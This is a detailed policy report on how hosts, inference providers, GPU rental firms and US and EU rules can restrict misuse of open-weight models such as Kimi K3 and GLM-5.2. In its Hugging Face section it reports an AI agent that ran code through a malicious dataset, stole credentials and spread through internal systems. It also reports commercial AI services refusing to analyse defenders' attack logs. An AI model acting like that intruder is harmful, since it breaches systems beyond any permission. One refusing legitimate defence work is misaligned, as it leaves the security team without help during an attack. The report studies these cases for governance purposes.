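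Hosts therefore no longer control access to some abilities. People can make fake nude images, write phishing messages or get answers to fairly hard science questions on a gaming computer, and new rules for hosts would not affect the copies they have. For about $14,000, a private buyer can also run a compressed GLM-5.2, with cyber skills somewhat below those of the best closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly all individuals still need a host to run Kimi K3 at full quality or to run hundreds of copies of any large model at once, and most probably will for another year or two.

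That delay affects only people with limited money. A large company, an intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group can buy a suitable server, download Kimi K3 once and run it without any host. Hosts have the most control over people who want the newest and largest models but cannot afford the hardware.

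## What inference providers can see and refuse

An inference provider can notice misuse much more easily than a hub can, because it handles every prompt and answer. How much of this traffic it examines depends largely on its contracts, in which it often promises customers that it will look at very little.

### From the catalogue to the closed account

A provider first decides which models to sell. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells access to models through its Bedrock service. In February 2026 it added six open-weight models, all from Chinese developers, and advertised them as matching the best models at a much lower cost, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). A provider can also stop selling a model, but customers may still run the weights another way. For example, when Google Cloud retires an open model from its managed service,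 it recommends an alternative that customers can deploy themselves.

Declining to sell a model probably has more effect on derivatives. Large providers have little commercial reason to offer the thousands of models with their refusals removed, so someone who wants one may need a provider that accepts customers' own weights. Bedrock's Custom Model Import feature accepts them, but only for certain architectures. In August 2026, *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026) found that five recent Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were not eligible. The obstacle was technical and unrelated to safety. Removing a model's refusals doesn't change its architecture, so an altered copy of an eligible model would pass this check.

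A provider can also verify who its customers are, and for closed models the publisher may take part. Customers who use Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock accept Anthropic's terms, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. They must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the model, and Anthropic can suspend them. Customers who use Alibaba's Qwen models through Bedrock buy from AWS, under AWS's terms and the licence Alibaba published with the weights. Alibaba has no similar relationship with them.

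Once a customer has access, the provider can filter requests and answers. Bedrock scans images for child sexual abuse material, and AWS may block the request and report it to the authorities. Such a filter runs separately from the model, so it also works on a model that no longer refuses anything.

Logs let a provider look back over many requests, which matters because a careful attacker can split a job into a hundred questions that each look harmless. The provider can also close the account. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the account holder with questions, and it may suspend customers who break its rules or don't reply. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that also lets AWS suspend a customer immediately once it has determined that a violation occurred.

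### What the contracts require

AWS stores much less customer traffic for open-weight models than for some closed ones. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all prompts and answers for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days. Software checks them for abuse, and AWS staff may review what it flags. For OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only the traffic that its software has flagged, also for up to 30 days. It exempts four OpenAI models, all open-weight, from this retention, including gpt-oss-120b.

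The exemption likely has more to do with licensing than with capability. OpenAI and Anthropic can make monitoring a condition of letting AWS sell their closed models, but the publisher of an open-weight model under a permissive licence cannot, because AWS does not need its permission. Capability may play some part, since gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025 and OpenAI's newer closed models could do more harm. But AWS lists no such storage for any open-weight model, including Chinese ones much newer than gpt-oss-120b.

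OpenRouter only passes requests on to providers. Its *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) bars business customers from using the service illegally, breaking the terms of any model they use, or creating a false identity. It makes customers solely responsible for following each model's terms. It also lets them offer the service to their own customers, so the company running the model may be two contracts away from the person who typed the prompt.

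| | Claude on Bedrock | Qwen or gpt-oss on Bedrock | OpenRouter, business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | What AWS or Anthropic forbids | What AWS or the model's licence forbids | Illegal uses and what the model's terms forbid |
| Who must follow the model's terms | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Who can suspend access | AWS or Anthropic | AWS | OpenRouter or the provider |
| Stored prompts and answers | All, for up to 30 days (Fable 5 and 5.1) | None as a rule, except suspected child abuse images | None by default, though the provider may store them |
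| Identity checks | Anthropic can ask customers to verify their identity | AWS can send questions by email | Customers must not give a false identity |

All three arrangements make the customer responsible for obeying the model's licence. This protects the host from blame, but a customer who intends to break the licence is unlikely to report it. AWS says it may use automated detection to look for violations of its own policy and the model maker's.

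Hosts can also add restrictions. Databricks, which sells data and AI services to businesses, bars customers from using the Kimi models it offers, or their output, to build competing AI systems. Moonshot's public licence for Kimi K3 has no such ban. Someone who pays to use K3 through Databricks may therefore have fewer rights than someone who downloads it for free.

### What providers promise not to keep

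Many providers offer zero data retention, which means they discard prompts and answers after handling a request. OpenRouter customers can turn this on for their whole account or for a single request, and OpenRouter then uses only providers that do not store the data.

Zero retention removes the logs of what customers asked, which are most of the evidence for closing an account over past misuse. Providers can still filter requests, because software can judge each one on arrival and then discard it. OpenRouter already does something similar for its public rankings. Its software sorts prompts into categories even when the customer has not allowed logging, and the company says it neither stores those prompts nor connects the categories to an account. A similar program could flag requests for malware, but OpenRouter would have to connect the result to an account before it could act against the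 customer.

Some information remains even with prompt logging off. OpenRouter's agreement covers data such as customers' internet addresses and the models and number of tokens they use, and customers cannot delete their activity logs. Investigators could perhaps learn that an account had used Kimi K3 heavily, but probably not what the account had used it for.

A provider has less control over a private deployment, in which the customer rents machines and runs its own copy of the model on them. The cloud company can still switch off the machines, but it ordinarily cannot filter or log requests, because the customer's own software handles the prompts. Google Cloud offered several ways to deploy Kimi K3 privately when the model came out.

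A government could ban both arrangements for powerful models, but many customers have good reasons to want them. A hospital does not want a cloud company to keep its patients' records for a month, and a store of everybody's prompts would attract thieves. A possible compromise, based on how AWS treats Claude Fable, is for the provider to keep data briefly, use it only to detect abuse, and exempt some customers. AWS has promised customers in one programme zero retention until the end of 2026. After that it will keep their traffic too, though it plans to let them control the encryption keys and the storage.

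### Hugging Face's attack logs

An inference provider's filter can refuse legitimate work, as happened after a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker, an AI agent, used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The security team had a record of more than 17,000 events from the attack, but the commercial services it tried first refused to analyse the record because it was full of real attack commands.

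With GLM-5.2 running on its own machines, the team did in hours work that would usually take days. Hugging Face did not know which model had carried out the attack when it published its account. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from one of its own tests, as OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* recounts.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, concluded that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". But the model's nationality was probably not the most important factor, because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself and no provider's filter could block its requests. The same would have been true of an American open-weight model on the same machines. Delangue told Forlini that defenders should not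 have to ask anyone's permission. In its written account, his company was more cautious and said that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The incident does show that filters can block legitimate work when delay is harmful. The filters apparently evaluated the text without regard to who sent it, and an attack command looks the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. AWS describes a similar problem for police analysts who review threats, and says that its layers of protection cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need.

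Such mistakes are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 security questions, of which 100 come from attackers, and its filter blocks 90% of the attackers' questions and 5% of everyone else's. It will block 90 questions from attackers and 4,995 from other people, so about 98% of its refusals will be mistakes. These figures are invented, but even a much more accurate filter would refuse many more defenders than attackers if attackers were rare enough.

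A provider could do better by using what it knows about its customers to approve security teams in advance and relax the filter for their accounts. OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit, proposes a more elaborate version in which a customer could prove that logs came from its own systems. OpenMined is building the tools for this, so it has an interest in the proposal. Either approach would give attackers a reason to steal approved accounts, and the intruder at Hugging Face did steal credentials. Still, a short list of approved security teams seems worth that risk because it would let them work during an attack.

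One case cannot show how often filters make such mistakes. Hugging Face did not name the services, describe the exact requests or say whether it had asked for an exemption. Nobody knows how many attackers the same filters turned away that month. The case also reveals little about companies that sell hosted access to open-weight models, because Hugging Face never tried a hosted copy of GLM-5.2. Such a company might have analysed the logs without objection, which would have helped Hugging Face but also suggested that the company was doing little to stop real attackers.

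### Kimi K3 and the American clouds

Moonshot AI kept some control over hosts through its licence for Kimi K3, whose weights it published on 27 July 2026. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

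The duty does not apply to companies that use K3 only internally, build it into a specific feature of a product, or merely relay requests to models that others host. OpenRouter therefore seems exempt when it relays a request, but most of the providers it relays to probably are not. Very popular products must also display the name "Kimi K3". The licence requires users to obey the law but bans no particular harmful uses, so its main purpose is evidently to bring in money.

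Even so, a publisher could use the same method for safety, since a separate agreement can require almost anything both sides accept, including identity checks or logs. Databricks' ban on building competitors may well come from such an agreement. A publisher that made safety a condition would still have to find out when a host ignored it, and would lose sales to less strict competitors. Hosts can also be careless about licences. Nvidia's trial page for K3 lists a "Modified MIT License", although the programmer Simon Willison noted that the K3 licence no longer uses that name (Willison (2026) quotes the new clause in full).

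On 26 August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about selling K3 through their clouds. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already raised the possibility of sanctions in July, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of secretly training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable (VOA Chinese, 2026). Moonshot denied that this explained K3's performance.

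Amazon added K3 to Bedrock anyway, under a deal that would give Moonshot a share of revenue based on use, TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* reported on 21 September. 吕's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026) also reported that Moonshot was still pursuing similar deals with other foreign clouds. Some of Microsoft's customers did not have to wait for a deal, because they had been able to use K3 since 30 July through Fireworks, a specialist provider that sells its service inside Microsoft's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

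The licence may also have made K3 easier for the US government to restrict. An American cloud can sell gpt-oss-120b indefinitely without dealing with OpenAI again, but its right to sell K3 depends on a contract with Moonshot. If the government sanctioned Moonshot and banned American companies from doing business with it, the large clouds would probably have to stop selling K3, even if none of the proposed laws on liability for hosting Chinese models passed.

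### Moving to another provider

There seems to be no public count of how open-weight use divides among providers, so it is hard to know how much of it any one provider could stop. Bedrock has more than 225,000 active customers, including over 80% of the Fortune 100, according to AWS's *ICYMI* (2026). That figure includes customers who use only closed models, and AWS does not say how many of them do.

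OpenRouter's public rankings are probably the most detailed source on what people do with hosted models, but they cover only requests that pass through OpenRouter. They omit, for example, a bank that uses Qwen directly through Bedrock, a company with a private deployment, and everyone who runs a model at home. Developers who choose a router probably also compare prices and try new models more than other customers do. The rankings can therefore help identify a model that is becoming popular, but they cannot show Amazon's or Fireworks' share of all open-weight use. Longpre and colleagues had similar doubts when they decided against using OpenRouter's data.

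Together, inference providers probably handle most use of the largest models. Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own infrastructure because it needs so much memory. But many providers began offering K3 quickly. Willison found that OpenRouter listed seven on the day Moonshot released the weights, most at the same price. Developers can also reach K3 through Vercel's rival router by setting the model's name in their code, according to *Kimi K3 is now available on AI Gateway*.

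A customer whom one provider refuses can usually buy access to the same weights from another within minutes. If seven providers each independently turned away 90% of abusive customers, all seven would refuse about 48% of them (0.9^7), and the other 52% would find a provider. If each turned away 99%, only about 7% would find one. In practice refusals are not independent, since providers may use the same filtering software or share the names of people they have banned, and both would make a willing provider harder to find. A single careless provider makes it easier, because abusive customers tell each other about it.

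A router could restrict a customer's access more than any one provider behind it. If OpenRouter closes an account, the customer loses access to all seven providers, at least until they sign up with one directly. But if only one provider objects, the router could send the next request to another. Under OpenRouter's agreement, customers are supposed to settle a suspension with the provider concerned, and there is no promise that the other providers will be told.

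Ordinary businesses find it harder than attackers to switch providers. A company may have built its software around Bedrock and stored its data there, and its lawyers may need months to approve a new supplier. An attacker with a prepaid card has none of these ties. Refusals by individual providers are therefore most effective against the customers governments worry about least, unless a law or an agreement makes the other providers refuse too.

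Such a law would have to reach providers abroad. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's Ascend chips supported K3 from its release, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026), and Moonshot also sells access directly. An American order could remove K3 from Bedrock but would have much less force against a service in China. Many Western companies would not send confidential data there, but someone planning a crime might see the distance from American police as an advantage. That person could also rent chips in the United States to run K3.

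## What GPU rental firms can know about their customers

A customer who rents AI chips usually gets a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one, though some firms rent out whole computers. The machine comes with little software, and the customer installs the rest. The customer then copies the model's weights onto it, runs them with a program such as vLLM and sends prompts over an encrypted connection. Unlike an inference provider, the rental firm doesn't have to process the prompts itself.

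Besides the account, the payment and the chip-hours, a GPU rental firm can measure a customer's network traffic and the power the chips draw. The size of a download can suggest which model the customer is using. If a customer downloaded about 1.56 terabytes from Hugging Face in late July 2026, the files were quite probably Kimi K3, since few published models are that large. But a copy of K3 with its refusals removed can be exactly the same size, and encryption hides the file names. A 60 GB download could be gpt-oss-120b, one of its derivatives or data unrelated to AI.

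In principle the firm could look further, since it controls the physical computer. Cloud contracts usually forbid this unless it is necessary to run the service or obey the law. Some newer chips can also encrypt a customer's data during processing, so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

### A cloud, a specialist and a marketplace

How well a rental firm knows its customers depends on how it sells. AWS asks new customers for an email address, a payment card and a phone number, which it confirms with a code. It has also given new accounts a starting quota of zero for its most powerful GPU machines, so customers have to request access and may have to explain why they need it. AWS's acceptable use rules cover rented machines as well as Bedrock, but it has no prompts to examine on rented machines, so it will often depend on a victim or another network to report abuse.

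Specialist firms rent out little besides GPUs. Some, such as CoreWeave, earn most of their money from a few very large customers on long contracts, and presumably know them well. Others, such as Runpod, let almost anyone open an account, buy credit and start a machine within minutes.

On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, customers rent chips from owners ranging from professional data centres to hobbyists with a few gaming cards. In 2025 a customer could join with an email address and pay in advance by card or cryptocurrency. The marketplace keeps the account and payment records, and the machine's owner ordinarily never learns who is using it. A rule requiring "the provider" to check customers would have to specify which of the two is responsible. The marketplace seems the better choice, because it is a single company and already takes the payment.

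Rental firms also have little reason to investigate small customers. Hyperstack's test of Kimi K3 cost about $2 per chip per hour. At that price, someone could run an altered gpt-oss-120b on one chip all weekend for about $96.

### The case for checking customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the best-known proposal for customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrowed the idea from banks, which must by law verify their clients' identities and report suspicious clients. They wanted the US government to set a threshold of computing power, adjusted over time, above which compute providers would verify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales. A rental firm can limit how much computing power a customer gets and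 cut off access at any time, whereas a seller loses control of a chip once it ships.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives compute providers four roles in AI regulation: securing the systems they host, keeping records for government, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules by limiting or ending service. Verification is the hardest because customers expect privacy. The paper argues that providers can learn a good deal from data they already collect for billing and maintenance, without reading customers' code. They can estimate a customer's total computation from chip-hours. Patterns of chip use and network traffic can suggest whether the customer is training a model or running one, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly.

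These are good reasons to regulate large training runs through compute providers. They don't apply well to open-weight models, because the publisher has already trained the model and a customer needs far fewer chips to run it. The provider can at best tell that some model is running.

### A finished model on a few chips

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 shows how large the gap is. It provisionally set the line for reporting a training run at 10^26 operations, a number that only the biggest developers could approach at the time. Suppose a customer rents 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to run Kimi K3, and each does 400 trillion useful operations a second:

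10^26 ÷ (32 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 7.8 × 10^9 seconds

The customer would need nearly 250 years to reach the reporting threshold, so they would never trigger a report, even if the threshold covered running a model as well as training one.

A single harmful job would also use far less computation than the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, Kimi K3 does two operations per token for each of the 104 billion weights it uses. Running it for 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed for each simulated cyberattack, would take about 2 × 10^19 operations, roughly a five-millionth of the threshold. Removing a model's refusals also takes very little computation compared with training it.

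Lowering the threshold far enough to catch these jobs would not help much. If it were set at 2 × 10^19 operations, one H100 would cross it in about 14 hours, so rental firms would have to report a large share of their ordinary customers, including university laboratories and companies running their own chatbots. Officials would receive a huge number of reports that didn't show which model each customer ran. Identity checks can cover small customers without anyone having to interpret their workloads, but they help only if the government already knows whom it is looking for, or if having given a real name deters people.

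### The customer-identification rule of January 2024

The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers on 29 January 2024. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and foreign firms that resell it, would have needed a written programme for verifying these customers and the people who ultimately own them. The required details included names, addresses, sources of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. Commerce could have exempted providers that ran a good programme against abuse. Under a separate requirement, providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

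The customer identification requirement came from an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, after foreign hackers had used rented American servers. The duty to report training came from President Biden's 2023 order. For open-weight models, the identification requirement would have been more useful because it had no minimum amount of computing power and would have covered a foreign customer renting a single chip.

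Cloud companies and their trade groups objected that the checks would be expensive, especially for small providers, and would drive foreign customers to foreign competitors. They also pointed out that a company has to check every customer to find out who is foreign, and that criminals can use stolen identities. The point about stolen identities is fair but incomplete, because banks face the same problem, and a stolen identity costs money and can fail later. The worry about foreign competitors is stronger where a customer needs only a few chips, which can be rented in many countries.

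Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for requiring reports of training runs. The 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still have completed the part on identifying customers, but the proposal seems to have stalled.

Customer checks returned in January 2026, when a US rule made them a condition of some licences to export advanced chips (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer had to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Applicants also had to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including users whose parent company was headquartered there.

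### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could generally rent one in another country. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS concluded that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014.

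The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mostly works around that opinion by regulating the chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a seller can't escape the rule by avoiding questions.

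The duty can also fall on the rental firm. If a data centre already has its chips and later starts supplying significant computing power to such customers, its owner or operator must get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Renting 760 H100s at $2 per chip-hour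 would cost roughly $1.1 million a month.

Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, calls this a low threshold that covers almost any AI data centre. It is low by the standards of frontier training. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a licence exception for what the Biden administration considered small amounts of computing power. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the limit at 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, more than twice the new threshold. But as Morrison Foerster describes it, the new threshold counts the computing power supplied to the customers in question, so a huge data centre with a few small Chinese customers could stay below it.

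The rule counts "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole, together, so operators can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. It is less clear whether the rule also counts unrelated Chinese customers in one data centre together. Its introduction refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Ten customers with 500 H100s each would be far over the threshold if counted together, but under it if counted separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the rule adds up computing power.

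A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says the risk of chips being diverted is higher in these countries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. These are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption applies only to this part of the rule, so an American cloud company that rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to the Chinese company ByteDance would still seem to need a licence under the first part.

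### When each part takes effect

Sources give different dates for the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, says BIS issued the rule on 16 November with immediate effect. The rule's text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, which was on 19 November.

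| Requirement | Who has to act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for chips going to a data centre above the threshold | Exporter or seller | From 19 November 2026 |
| Licence when a data centre newly begins such a service | Owner, operator or whoever transfers the chips | From 19 November 2026 |
| Licence for a data centre that was already providing it | Owner or operator | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
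| Licence for chips going to the five named countries | Exporter or seller, unless the buyer is American and the exporter reports | From 19 November 2026 |
| Public comments | Anyone | Until 19 January 2027 |

Some shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period. If data centres that were already serving Chinese companies miss the deadline, the stated consequence is that they "face future export restrictions". Losing access to American suppliers would be a serious penalty for most data centres, because they need replacements and want newer chips every few years. A firm that has all the chips it needs might still be tempted to ignore the threat for a while.

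### Customers, not models

The November 2026 rule depends on who the customer is, not on which model the customer runs. If ByteDance rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run an American open-weight model, the data centre needs a licence. If a French company rents the same chips to run Kimi K3, the restriction on Chinese customers does not apply, even if the company has removed the model's refusals. A customer's software matters only if it is a recommender system.

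The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models that could support foreign military and intelligence work. Rental firms usually can't examine their customers' models, so the headquarters test is a workable substitute. Companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips directly, wherever the chips were going, as BIS (2026) had restated in guidance in May.

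The same rule formally abolishes a control that did depend on the model, the AI Diffusion Rule's export classification for the weights of very capable models. That classification covered only closed weights, and BIS never enforced it.

The threshold also suits training better than running finished models. At 32 H100s per copy, a Chinese company could run 23 copies of Kimi K3 in one data centre without reaching 12 million TPP. If it needed 100 copies, it could perhaps rent from five unconnected operators, since separate copies don't need to communicate. Splitting a large training run this way would slow it badly because the chips have to exchange data constantly. An individual in China who rents 32 H100s abroad reaches about 4% of the threshold.

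The new requirement also appears not to apply to chips rented inside the United States. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and its summary refers to overseas data centres, whereas a chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have covered such rentals, at least for identity checks.

The rule also covers "indirect" access to computing power, which could be harder to apply to inference providers. If a Malaysian company runs Kimi K3 and sells answers to a Chinese company, the Chinese company benefits from the chips without controlling them. Counting that as indirect access would extend the rule to much hosted AI. If indirect access meant only resold chips, a Chinese company could buy as many answers as it wanted.

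### Objections from industry and the replies

Shortly before the rule came out, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) cited a report by The Information that Nvidia had opposed wider rules for overseas data centres. Nvidia has a clear interest in the matter because data centres that rent to Chinese companies buy its chips. Its position in Washington may have weakened in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

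Chinese companies dominate the market for rented computing power in Southeast Asia, according to Garcia Herrero. 황 reports that DayOne, a Singapore data centre operator, received 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believed to be ByteDance. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of the year, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders are now reassessing the risk. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal.

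Supporters of the rule can reply that this is how it is supposed to work. If banks refuse to finance data centres built for customers the United States wants to exclude, the government doesn't have to inspect each data centre. But the losses fall largely on Malaysian and Singaporean companies that were acting lawfully. An American competitor in the same countries can still get chips without a licence, provided the exporter reports the sales. This gives the other companies reason to suspect that the rule also serves commercial ends.

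In the rule, BIS also comments on whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good grounds to object if BIS now treats those arrangements as violations. BIS describes the new control as a logical extension of the old ones, which is reasonable as policy but doesn't establish what the law was before.

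Rental firms will find it easier to screen for names than to trace ownership. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia advised data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies, including Megaspeed. Any firm can check its customers against that list, but finding the ultimate parent of a new company in Singapore may take lawyers and foreign company records, and the owners can use several layers of subsidiaries. BIS expects data centres to look for indirect ownership and control. A large cloud provider can probably do this, but a marketplace that asks customers only for an email address would have to change its sign-up process if it ever approached the threshold.

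Congress could go further and bring remote access itself under export control. ABC News reports that the House has passed a bill by New York Republican Michael Lawler to do this. If it became law, BIS could regulate the rental of a chip without first establishing that the chip was exported or transferred. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

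## Laws that already bind hosts

Hubs and inference providers already have legal duties in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. Legislators wrote most of these duties for posts, pictures and songs, so it is often unclear whether they cover a stored model or only what people make with it. In all three places, the law is also more lenient toward a company that stores other people's files than toward one that runs a model and sells the results.

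### Hosting immunity in the European Union

The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers any service that stores information at a user's request. A host is not liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it keeps its immunity only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it. The Act sets no fixed deadline. It also bars governments from making hosts monitor everything they store, so an EU member state could not order Hugging Face to test all 3 million of its models.

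A host usually learns of illegal content through a procedure called notice and action, which requires every host to let people report content electronically. A report should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact address and, except in cases of child sexual abuse, name the person reporting it. The report gives the host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A report about a page that offers to make fake nude images of classmates would probably meet this test, but one about a language model with its refusals removed probably would not, because no EU law clearly forbids sharing such a model.

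The host must handle each report diligently, tell the person who made it the decision, and give the uploader reasons for any removal. If it neglects these duties, it risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Removal, however, is only a condition of immunity from liability. A hub that reads a valid report and leaves the model up loses that immunity, but someone must still show that another law makes it liable.

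The Act defines illegal content broadly, as information that breaks EU or national law either in itself or through a related activity, such as selling a banned product. A model file is surely information, and offering a banned AI tool looks like such an activity, although no court seems to have ruled on this.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. Hugging Face has 18 million registered users worldwide, so it appears to fall well short, though the Act also counts visitors without accounts.

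An inference provider has a much weaker claim to immunity. It picks the models it sells, and its own machines produce the answers, so it does more than store what a user gave it. It is closer to a host when a customer uploads their own weights, as with Bedrock's import feature.

### Who counts as a provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on "providers", meaning anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

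Under the same guidelines, a company that uploads its model to a repository run by another company is the model's provider. OpenAI is therefore the provider of gpt-oss-120b, and Hugging Face is not, no matter how many copies it distributes. Hugging Face is a provider only of models it makes itself, such as SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the Commission's threshold.

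The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source providers are excused from the documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Kimi K3 would exceed that threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens, a normal amount for such a model. Its licence probably disqualifies it from the exemption anyway, because the guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses.

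People who modify a general-purpose model become providers only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took about 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, so a modifier would have to use about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Removing the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computation. Nearly everyone who uploads an adapter or an uncensored version to a hub therefore has no duties under these rules.

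Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but it has no matching power over a hub that stores a copy. It could perhaps argue that a withdrawn model is illegal content under the Digital Services Act, but that argument is untested.

### The EU ban on undressing systems

The European Union set the clearest new rule on harmful image tools in July, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. The regulation bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

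A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. Under the AI Act, intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in instructions, advertising and documentation, so an innocent description could help a dishonest uploader. Regardless of the description, a provider also breaks the ban if the system's design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The image editors that undressed a person at a plain request in the AI Forensics audit seem to meet the foreseeability part of this second test, and few of the audited Spaces had any filter.

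The regulation's introduction lists safeguards that might be adequate, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. Providers that keep control of the system by offering it through a website may have to do more. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. This is sensible because a publisher cannot update copies on other people's computers, but the text does not specify how much an open-weight publisher has to do before release.

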